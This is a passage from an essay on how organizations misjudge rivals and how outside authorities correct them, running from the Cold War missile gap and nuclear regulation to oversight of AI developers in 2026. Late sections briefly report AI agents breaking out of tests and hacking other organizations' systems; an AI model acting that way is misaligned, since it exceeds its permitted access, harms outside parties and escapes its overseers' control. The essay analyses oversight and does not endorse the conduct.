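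The CIA had no authority to analyze foreign forces, which was the armed services' job. But its economists, under Edward Proctor, were allowed to estimate Soviet military spending, and they used that permission to get the data on bombers. In photographs taken by attachés, they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore probably building Bison bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten in its forecast. If so, the Soviets would have only about half as many bombers as officially estimated.

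Proctor's analysts had their own interest in proving the Air Force wrong, because it was a good way to get the part they wanted in Washington's most important estimates. But that interest gave them a reason to look for mistakes, and anyone with the photographs could check their count.

The dispute was still unsettled in October 1957, when the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The estimators then dropped the large bomber forecast and decided that the Soviets were building missiles instead. In Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. It clearly failed the third test, because it kept its conclusion after losing the reason for it.

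The CIA also accepted the estimate of 500 missiles, though it did not buy missiles itself. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) attributes the overestimate to the shock of Sputnik, the boasts of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and a severe shortage of evidence. An organization can overestimate a threat for those reasons even when it gains nothing by doing so.

### The missile gap

Radar and other sensors let the Americans watch Soviet missile tests from outside the Soviet Union, and by the summer of 1958 they had counted only six tests of intercontinental missiles. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing most of them. Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, took him to see Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA. An investigation found no evidence for Lanphier's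 claim. His Air Force sources may have been counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

Lanphier's company had found that a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country that had made only six could not soon have the forecast 100 missiles ready. Lanphier correctly saw that the two figures conflicted, but with poor information he concluded that the number of tests must be wrong. Over the following months, the CIA slowly concluded that the forecast was wrong instead.

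In August 1959 Dulles consulted a panel of missile experts, who had expected the Soviets to have made 30 to 40 tests by then. The Soviets had made 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and most of the agencies stopped describing it as a crash program. But they still expected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's near-term estimate of 185 was within that range.

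The agencies disagreed much more about later years. The table shows how many intercontinental missiles they expected the Soviets to have ready in mid-1963. The last row comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and the others come from a history by two CIA analysts that Bird and Bird reprint. The actual number of launchers was 91.

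| Date of estimate | Air Force | CIA or majority | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 700 | 400 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 550 | 150–300 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | about 250 | 75–125 | joined the majority |

The differences match the agencies' interests. A large Soviet missile force justified more money for the Air Force, some of which would otherwise have gone to the Army and Navy. But in August 1960 the Air Force's estimate was 609 missiles too high and the CIA's was 309 too high. The CIA therefore shared about half of the Air Force's error, and only the rest can plausibly be attributed to the Air Force's own interests.

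The Army's and Navy's estimates came closest, partly because the accurate answer happened to suit their interests. The Navy's intelligence chief had worked on the American bomb and had refused for years to believe that the Soviets could build one. British intelligence is a better comparison, because it had much the same raw information and no stake in the American budget. Its estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles were more accurate than the American ones, although its estimates of shorter-range missiles were relatively poor.

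### Photographs, a spy and a skeptical president

To refute the Air Force, the CIA had to show that missiles were absent from a very large country. Analysts knew roughly where to look, because only railways could move such heavy missiles. In April 1960 a working group reported on about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed one, the test range. Many of the locations came from a list that the Air Force had been slow to share.

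Roland Inlow, Proctor's deputy, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. The Air Force replied that the searchers were missing the evidence. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If they took finding nothing as a sign that the enemy was good at hiding, no search on the ground could have changed their minds.

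U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union by May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down and the flights stopped. That August, the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had hardly any intercontinental missiles. Satellite photographs that summer showed that many suspected missile sites were empty and others were still under construction.

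On September 21, 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States. The real number that summer was four. The first Soviet missile had been too cumbersome to use widely, and the Soviets had decided to wait for a better one. But the same evidence confirmed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

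The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. The satellites had by then given good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas, so the Air Force could still argue that the rest contained missiles. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission later that year. Even the Air Force, the agency with the most to lose, responded to the photographs, cutting its forecast for 1963 by more than half between June and September.

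President Eisenhower had resisted the panic earlier because he had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster went through the old estimates and told him about the imaginary second factory. After that, Eisenhower was much less inclined to believe in a new gap.

The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* explains that answering the charge of a missile gap would have revealed American spying, so Richard Nixon did not answer it in the 1960 election, and John F. Kennedy, who used the charge in his campaign, won.

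Even experts outside government could be misled. After 1958, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, got its intelligence only from the Air Force. Its analysts tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with as few as 150 missiles and thought they were being cautious. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

### Why the buildup continued

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told reporters early in 1961 that the Soviets probably had no more intercontinental missiles than the United States, although the new administration had little reason to announce that there was no missile gap. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* describes the uproar, which soon reached the White House.

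*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written around the time of the September estimate, recommended increasing the country's land- and submarine-based missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. The armed services wanted 3,569. McNamara thought the extra missiles would destroy few additional targets and were not worth their cost of about $10 billion. Better knowledge of the rival may have helped him refuse the largest requests, but he still planned a fifteenfold increase against a rival he thought had 25 to 50 launchers.

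He also built because he wanted enough missiles to survive a surprise attack and then strike Soviet bases as well as cities, and because he expected the Soviets to have 200 to 400 missiles by mid-1964. McNamara (1967) said in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, delivered in San Francisco, that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers at sea. He also admitted that it would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

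By then some people supported the buildup for reasons that did not depend on any particular estimate. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Johnson's budget director, Kermit Gordon, proposed saving $571 million on Minuteman and listed the objections he expected. Satellite photographs could address only one of them, that estimates of the Soviets were uncertain. The others were that the plan already gave the Air Force much less than it had wanted, and that Congress and the public would struggle to accept a budget with no further increase in strategic forces.

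### The bomb after Germany

American scientists had seen a stronger version of this in the Second World War. Many of them joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how close the Germans were to a bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a leading German physicist had left in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

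Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project only to deter Hitler, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up their bomb program. The project continued, and he is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

Most of his colleagues did not know what Alsos had found, and officials could reasonably suspect that the Germans had planted the papers. Neither explanation applies after May 1945, when Germany surrendered and everyone knew that it had no bomb, but the scientists still tested theirs in July.

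Rotblat later wrote that some of his colleagues had stayed out of scientific curiosity, that others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and that a few feared for their careers. The war with Japan was a serious reason, and someone who gave it sincerely wasn't necessarily rationalizing, but it wasn't the reason the project had started. Rotblat also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in early 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. News about Germany was irrelevant to anyone who agreed with Groves.

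If American intelligence learned tomorrow that China was five years behind in AI, developers could similarly say, some of them sincerely, that they were building it to cure diseases or to stay ahead of one another.

### Outsiders chosen for their views

In 1976 the CIA asked outside experts to check its work on the Soviet Union, in a review that resembled the independent check missing in the 1950s. Critics had been pressing President Gerald Ford's administration, saying the agency underestimated Soviet strength. Their criticism had some basis, because after the embarrassment of the missile gap, American estimates of Soviet missiles had been too low for several years. CIA director George H. W. Bush approved the expert panels, known as Team B, which studied the same secret evidence as the agency's own analysts.

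The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims. Its report acknowledged that the organizers had picked members known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. They reached a darker conclusion, that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The panel also looked for a Soviet system that could find American submarines without using sound. It found no evidence of one and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one undetected. It forecast that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as they turned out to have.

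Team B's members were independent of the CIA, but they already held the view they had been asked to test. The 1959 missile panel had a better design. Its members came from the Army, Navy and Air Force missile programs and from several companies, so most of them had something to gain, but they did not all gain from the same answer. They also began by predicting the number of tests, and later evidence could contradict that prediction.

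### Scientists who talked to the other side

Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately from 1957. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that these contacts helped change Soviet thinking about missile defense.

Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with shooting down incoming missiles. When McNamara urged Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967 to limit such defenses, Kosygin replied angrily that defense was moral and attack was not. American scientists had been arguing at Pugwash since 1964 that these defenses would lead the other side to build more missiles. If a country needs 100 missiles to get through in order to deter an attack, and its rival builds a defense that stops half of those fired, the country will build 200. If the defense turns out not to work, the rival faces twice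 as many missiles as before.

Soviet scientists were skeptical at first, but several came to accept the argument and repeated it to their leaders. The most senior of these scientists had direct access to those leaders. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited each to two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site.

It is hard to say how much the scientists contributed. The Soviet missile defense around Moscow worked poorly, and the United States had started building one that the Soviets wanted to stop. Either could have led the Soviets to negotiate, but neither explains why Soviet officials began to use the argument they had heard from American scientists. The scientists were unusually credible because many of them opposed their own government's plans for a missile defense.

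This correction differed from the one that Corona made possible. The Americans could count Soviet missiles from photographs, but the Soviets had to talk to Americans to learn how they would respond to a new defense.

### Who assesses Chinese AI

American officials can find out how good Chinese models are without relying on a developer. In April 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose parameters anyone can download. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. In an earlier test, CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models.

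The center doesn't sell AI, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology. NIST, the center's parent agency, announced its evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models with a quote from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." Lutnick had an interest in making Chinese models look bad, while a company that wants lighter regulation benefits from making them look nearly as good as American ones.

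The estimates are nevertheless similar. Chan told Congress in April that the gap was several months or more, and Anthropic's estimate in May was much the same. By the second test, this agreement is evidence against serious bias. It is weaker evidence if the estimates all relied on similar public benchmarks, and it covers only models the companies have released.

Outsiders have to judge Chinese intentions mainly from documents and spending. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI, although the five-year plan published in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also finds no concerted government effort to centralize the country's computing power.

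That last sign resembles Inlow's missing construction workers. It is more convincing than the documents because a government can more easily leave a secret goal out of a published plan than hide the movement of hundreds of thousands of chips. But finding no evidence is informative only if the searchers would have noticed it, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how well those agencies are watching.

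The Pentagon used to have a small office, the Office of Net Assessment, that made long-term comparisons of American and foreign military strength. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, ran it from 1973 to 2015. He argued for years that the CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy and so underestimated the burden of military spending on it. The view was unwelcome at the CIA but largely correct. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed, reassigned its staff and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's priorities. Critics in Congress had complained that the office wasted money on outside studies. Even so, a defense secretary who has declared AI a race needs people whose job is to tell him if he is wrong, and they will find that harder in an office designed around his priorities.

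### Why AI is harder to photograph

Analysts can estimate roughly how many chips a data center contains from satellite images of its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But the images don't show whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or standing idle. Chinese companies also train models in data centers abroad, so a data center's location is weak evidence of who is using it.

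Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and needs distinctive installations. Military and civilian AI often work in the same way on the same machines, so checking what a country is doing would mean looking into its military and commercial secrets. The evaluators Amodei proposes would have that kind of access to American companies, but no American has it in China.

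Photographs don't show better training methods. Suppose analysts estimate from a photograph that a site has 100,000 chips, give or take 20 percent. If its owner's methods could be between a third as efficient as the best American ones and equally efficient, the site could match anywhere from 27,000 to 120,000 chips using those American methods. The chip count alone is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, and not knowing the methods raises that to 4.5. This matters more if Anthropic's Jared Kaplan is right that recent progress has come mostly from algorithms.

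AI also leaves less time to react. McNamara could reject the services' largest requests partly because he expected to notice a Soviet buildup in time to respond, and American factories could deliver additional Minuteman missiles in about 26 months. A developer that learned of a Chinese breakthrough might have only a few months before it mattered. People who expect AI to speed up its own development therefore have a better reason than the generals of 1960 to act on incomplete evidence. They also have a better reason to pay for good intelligence, since they would have less time to correct a mistake.

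Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that uncertainty about rivals, more than AGI itself, is likely to make countries miscalculate. She concludes that a faster race could be safer if it were also more transparent, because the dangerous period of guessing would be shorter. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies in his chapter that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Hurried competitors also have reason to hide what they are doing, so Kreps's fast and transparent race may be hard to arrange.

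Outsiders can study Chinese AI far more directly than Americans could study Soviet missiles. When the CIA was estimating the weight of a Soviet intercontinental missile from radar data, no American had ever seen one. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run DeepSeek's model. If Chinese companies stop publishing their models, American officials will lose their best source of evidence and have to rely more on guesses about what the companies are hiding.

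### Contacts in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Transformer noted a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. By November, the governments' plans included the dialogue on testing methods.

Two rival governments could usefully start by discussing how they test AI models. American agencies made some progress on the missile gap in 1959 when they began counting missiles on launchers, because missiles in storage posed no immediate threat. If the two governments measured models the same way, they would at least be disagreeing about the same quantity. But neither is likely to hand over its best unreleased models for testing, so discussing methods would provide limited information about those models.

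Since 2023, Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and jointly proposed limits on what AI systems should be allowed to do. These meetings are the nearest equivalent to the Pugwash conferences. Some of the Chinese participants advise their government. There is no public evidence yet that they have changed its policy, but the Pugwash scientists took about eight years to change government policy.

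Americans who take part can face political attacks. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, the group funded by Meta, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. He could be right that Beijing wants Americans to build fewer data centers. But an organization that opposes regulation by pointing to China also has a reason to discourage meetings where Americans might learn that the Chinese are a smaller or greater threat than it claims.

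## Correction by authority outside the organization

In 1937, the British cabinet had to decide whether to overrule the Royal Air Force, which thought fighters could not stop bombers. The evidence was incomplete because no war had yet tested this. People with authority over an organization can correct its plans by overruling it even without a decisive new fact, but they may be wrong themselves.

### Fighters against bombers

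The RAF became independent in 1918, and for years afterwards the army and navy wanted their aircraft back. Hugh Trenchard, who led it through the 1920s, argued that bombers could win a war almost by themselves by wrecking the enemy's industry and morale. This would justify a separate air force, which Britain arguably did not need if aircraft mainly helped troops and ships. His view also implied that fighters were of little use and that the only real defense was to bomb the enemy harder. Politicians came to share his view, and in 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through."

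British planners estimated in 1937 that 60 days of German bombing might kill 600,000 people. They had extrapolated from a small number of raids in the First World War. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians during the entire Second World War.

Trenchard's view was reasonable in the 1920s, when fighters were barely faster than bombers and nobody could see a raid coming in time to meet it. Both conditions changed in the mid-1930s. In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins detected a bomber several miles away by the radio waves it reflected, which led to radar. Two much faster fighters, the Hurricane and the Spitfire, first flew within about a year. The Air Staff's 1937 plan still called for 90 bomber squadrons at home and only 38 fighter squadrons.

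Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defense, was a lawyer with no military reputation. In December 1937 he told the cabinet that Germany could not count on winning a long war and would therefore try to knock Britain out quickly. The RAF's first job was to survive that attack, and it did not need to deliver a similar one. Fighters were also much cheaper than heavy bombers, which pleased the Treasury. The Air Staff objected, but the cabinet sided with Inskip, and by the end of 1938 the plan included 50 fighter squadrons.

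More fighters would have achieved little without Hugh Dowding. As the officer in charge of RAF research, he had supported radar and the new fighters, and in 1936 he became the first head of Fighter Command. He organized a system that ministers could fund but could not have designed themselves. Radar stations and ground observers reported to a central room, staff removed duplicate reports, and controllers directed the pilots by radio.

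In the summer of 1940, Fighter Command stopped the German air force from winning control of the sky over southern England. British bombers did worse than the Air Staff had hoped. A 1941 study of photographs found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

Posen uses this case to show that civilians overrule their soldiers when danger grows. The civilians did overrule them here, but Inskip was partly looking for a cheaper air force and might have reached the same conclusion even if radar had turned out to be useless. The cabinet also kept a large bomber program, so the change was smaller than the story suggests.

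### A regulator that promoted reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the safety of American reactors today. Before it existed, a 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging and regulating nuclear power, according to the NRC's *History*. The AEC's success therefore depended on the growth of an industry whose dangers it was supposed to judge.

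The Atomic Energy Commission believed that serious accidents were too unlikely to hold back the growth of nuclear power. A 1957 study estimated that a reactor accident in which every safety system failed could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission relied on a poll of experts to maintain that such an accident was very improbable. It had little else to rely on because hardly any commercial reactors were running.

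The nuclear industry then grew faster than anyone had expected. Utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Manufacturers were designing plants of up to 1,000 megawatts when nobody had operated one larger than about 200. The NRC reports that between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent, so each person had nearly five times as much work. Utilities still complained that licensing was too slow, and one executive called it a modern Spanish Inquisition.

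The regulators themselves had doubts. Clifford Beck, one of their senior officials, told Congress in 1967 that nobody could say with certainty that a large release of radioactivity would never happen. The regulators worried most that a broken pipe would drain a reactor's cooling water and let its core melt. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1971, the emergency cooling water failed to reach the simulated core. The commission held hearings on emergency cooling from January 1972 to July 1973, and some researchers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its standards.

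On October 11, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law that abolished the commission. The NRC took over safety, and a new energy research agency took over development. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of both agencies to January 19, 1975. Congress wanted both to correct the old commission and, after the oil embargo of 1973, to bring energy research together in one agency. The bill's sponsor, Chet Holifield, had supported nuclear power for decades. Critics and supporters of the industry could therefore vote for the same bill.

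The NRC (2014) credits the separation with making oversight believable, as one would expect it to. Its handling of a study begun by the old commission is better evidence. The study compared the risk of reactor accidents with dangers such as meteorites, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary after outside reviewers criticized it. An agency that also had to promote reactors would have found that much harder.

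Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of the NRC's staff had come from its predecessor and were slow to change their habits after the law changed their duties.

### The race to build a supersonic airliner

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union was planning one too. In June 1963, the same week the airline Pan Am reserved six Concordes, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would build its own supersonic airliner. Supporters warned that airlines would otherwise buy foreign aircraft and the country would lose its lead in aviation. The government agreed to pay most of the development cost because Boeing and the airlines would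 not risk that much of their own money.

The Federal Aviation Agency, later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ran the program and also certified aircraft as safe. It expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners. In 1964 it had military jets fly over Oklahoma City for six months, making about eight sonic booms a day, to see whether people would tolerate the noise. About a quarter of the residents said they could not learn to live with it. If supersonic airliners couldn't fly at full speed over land, they would lose many of their most profitable routes.

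In 1969 a panel of government advisers under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending federal support for an American supersonic airliner. The Nixon administration kept the panel's report secret and continued to request funding, so Garwin testified against the airplane before Congress the following year. Economists who often disagreed, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, also opposed the subsidy. If the airplane was going to make money, private investors should have been willing to pay for it.

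Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion. The Senate vote was 51 to 46. The British-French and Soviet programs both finished their airplanes but lost money. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines, and the Soviet airliner carried passengers for less than a year. Meanwhile, airlines around the world bought Boeing's slower 747.

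The critics were partly lucky. Fuel became far more expensive after 1973, which hurt supersonic airliners, with their high fuel use, more than anyone in Congress had foreseen, and some of the critics' warnings about damage to the atmosphere went beyond what was then known. But the supporters' warning that foreigners would take over the market was wrong mainly because the market was so small. Supporters had shown that rivals were building supersonic airliners, but not that beating them was worthwhile.

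### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leaders of the wartime bomb project, whether to make that effort.

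The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. None of the members present supported such an effort. They expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, so that it would mostly kill civilians. But they wanted a larger supply of ordinary nuclear weapons, and recommended producing more bomb material and speeding up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

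Six of the eight members who signed wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They answered the argument that the Soviets might build one by saying that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them." They also argued that if the Soviets used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with hydrogen bombs. Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed asking other countries to join a pledge to renounce the bomb. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States would probably be able to detect a test.

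Most of the commissioners also opposed an all-out program. But the commission said in its report to the president, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it could not finally settle the question itself. President Harry Truman settled it on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that reportedly lasted seven minutes. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he decided the United States had no choice.

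The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* dates the first Soviet one to 1955 and adds that Oppenheimer changed his mind after 1951, when Edward Teller's work showed that the weapon was possible.

The physicist York judged decades later, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the advice had been basically correct. The United States had time to spare because its atomic bombs were also becoming more powerful, and in November 1952 it tested one about 25 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. But the advisers were too hopeful about the Soviets, who they thought might not build a hydrogen bomb within ten years. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later thought that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States could probably have waited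 safely, but waiting was unlikely to have stopped the Soviets.

In 1954 the government held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, and its lawyer questioned him about his advice on the hydrogen bomb. In an exchange reprinted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded that the statement he had signed opposed the program itself and not only a crash program. He lost his security clearance, and other scientists learned that they could be punished for unwelcome advice.

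### What the interventions needed

Correction required someone with the legal power to change the decision. The cabinet had that power in 1937, and Congress had it in 1971 and 1974. The hydrogen bomb advisers could only recommend, so their advice had no effect once the president disagreed.

Control of the money made it much easier for outside authorities to correct an organization. Congress ended the supersonic airliner program by declining to fund it for another year. But breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission required a new law, which Congress passed 20 years after giving the commission its conflicting duties.

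The people in authority also needed someone who understood the subject. Inskip knew little about aircraft, but a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard had been working on air defense since 1935. Garwin had seen the government's figures on the airliner. In each success, at least some of the knowledge came from people inside or close to the organization, such as Dowding and the researchers who testified about emergency cooling.

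The advisers of 1949 knew a lot and had allies among the commissioners, so knowledge and allies are not enough without the power to decide. Four well-known cases can't show that the other conditions are always necessary, but they are useful for judging the oversight that AI developers face.

### Who can stop an AI developer

Congress could not end the AI race by cutting off funding, as it did with the supersonic airliner, because private investors and customers supply most of the developers' money. Outsiders therefore depend more on legal power, and few of them have much of it as of December 2026.

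| Overseer | What it can do | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Check the company's controls and report problems | No, unless the company gives it a veto |
| Outside auditor | Assess whether the controls work | No |
| Board of directors | Order changes and replace the chief executive | Yes, if it can withstand owners and staff |
| European Commission | Inspect a model, fine its developer, restrict or recall the model | Yes, on the European market |
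| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models by agreement | No |
| Employees whom whistleblower laws protect | Tell officials about dangers | No |
| Embedded evaluators | See much of what employees see | No |

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September have agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that they should have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

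A safety team can be right and still make no difference. Basu cites a New York Times report, published the day the companies signed, that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from people inside the company. Months later, OpenAI's models started breaking into other organizations' systems. The executives might also have dismissed warnings from another team that could only report them.

Under the accord, an independent committee of each company's board should also make sure that the company fixes the problems its auditors find. Directors have legal power, but owners and staff can make it hard to use. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who defy him. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

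Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its board from this kind of pressure. The trustees own no shares in the company, and the trust is designed to choose a majority of the directors. In principle, it could produce a board willing to stop a model at great expense. There is no public record of the directors overruling the company's executives on such a question, so nobody knows how the trust would work in a crisis.

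### Europe's powers and their limits

The European Union (EU) comes closest to having an outside authority that can change a developer's decision. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can ask a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a company's promises binding, which nobody can do with the promises in the White House Accord.

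Companies that refuse risk a fine of up to 3 percent of their yearly sales. For a company with sales of $68 billion a year, Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. If a new model raised those sales by a hypothetical 20 percent, the added sales would equal the fine in about eight weeks, so the fine alone might not stop a hurried release. The power to take a model off the market is a stronger threat.

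Neither power clearly covers what developers do before they release anything. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, over agents that broke out of tests and hacked other organizations. So far the Commission has only asked for information. The law exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers the incidents.

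This gap matters especially in a race, because a developer could withdraw a model from European customers and keep using it to build the next one. If the lawyers who doubt the law's reach are right, Europe has more influence over which models people buy than over how fast developers advance.

### Knowledge without a veto

American officials have been moving toward closer inspection of AI models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements made in May for the Commerce Department to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It calls them a sharp change from a policy of prioritizing rapid innovation to beat China. But an agreement to test a model does not give the department power to block it. When the government reportedly took Anthropic's best models off the market in June, it showed that it could stop a developer, but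 companies had no settled rules for predicting when it would.

California's 2025 law on frontier models protects employees who report a danger to the authorities, if their job includes assessing the most serious risks. Such laws could give officials testimony like that on emergency cooling, from people who know the work and don't have to resign to speak about it. Officials would still need the power to act on what they heard.

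The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would know even more. He says in his November essay that Anthropic has begun working with some. Outsiders with the same access as employees could notice a problem before a model was finished, and would have less reason to explain it away. But unless someone gives them a veto, they will be in the same position as the advisers of 1949, who understood the hydrogen bomb better than the president did but could only send their advice to the commission.

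In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also asks for an authority that could act on such findings. He proposes that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as the FAA can ground an airplane. He adds that the law would need to prevent officials from favoring or punishing companies for political reasons.

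Courts can also change a company's behavior by making it pay for harm it causes. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that this is useful but not enough alone. Courts mostly act after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

Any of these overseers would need enough people to keep up. At the rate Google released models in the autumn of 2026, auditors who needed eight weeks for each model would have had to examine four or five at once. Reactor regulators fell behind in the 1960s even though each plant took years to build.

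### Overseers who side with the company

Regulators can come to share the interests of the industry they oversee, which economists call capture. The FAA, the agency Amodei wants to imitate, is an example. It ran the supersonic airliner program while also being responsible for safety, and it had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996. Later it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of them crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But flying on American airlines has become very safe over the same decades, so a regulator that is sometimes too close to its industry can still do a lot of good.

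A more basic weakness of the White House Accord is that each company hires its own auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Even an honest auditor may give a client the benefit of the doubt when it depends on that client for its next contract.

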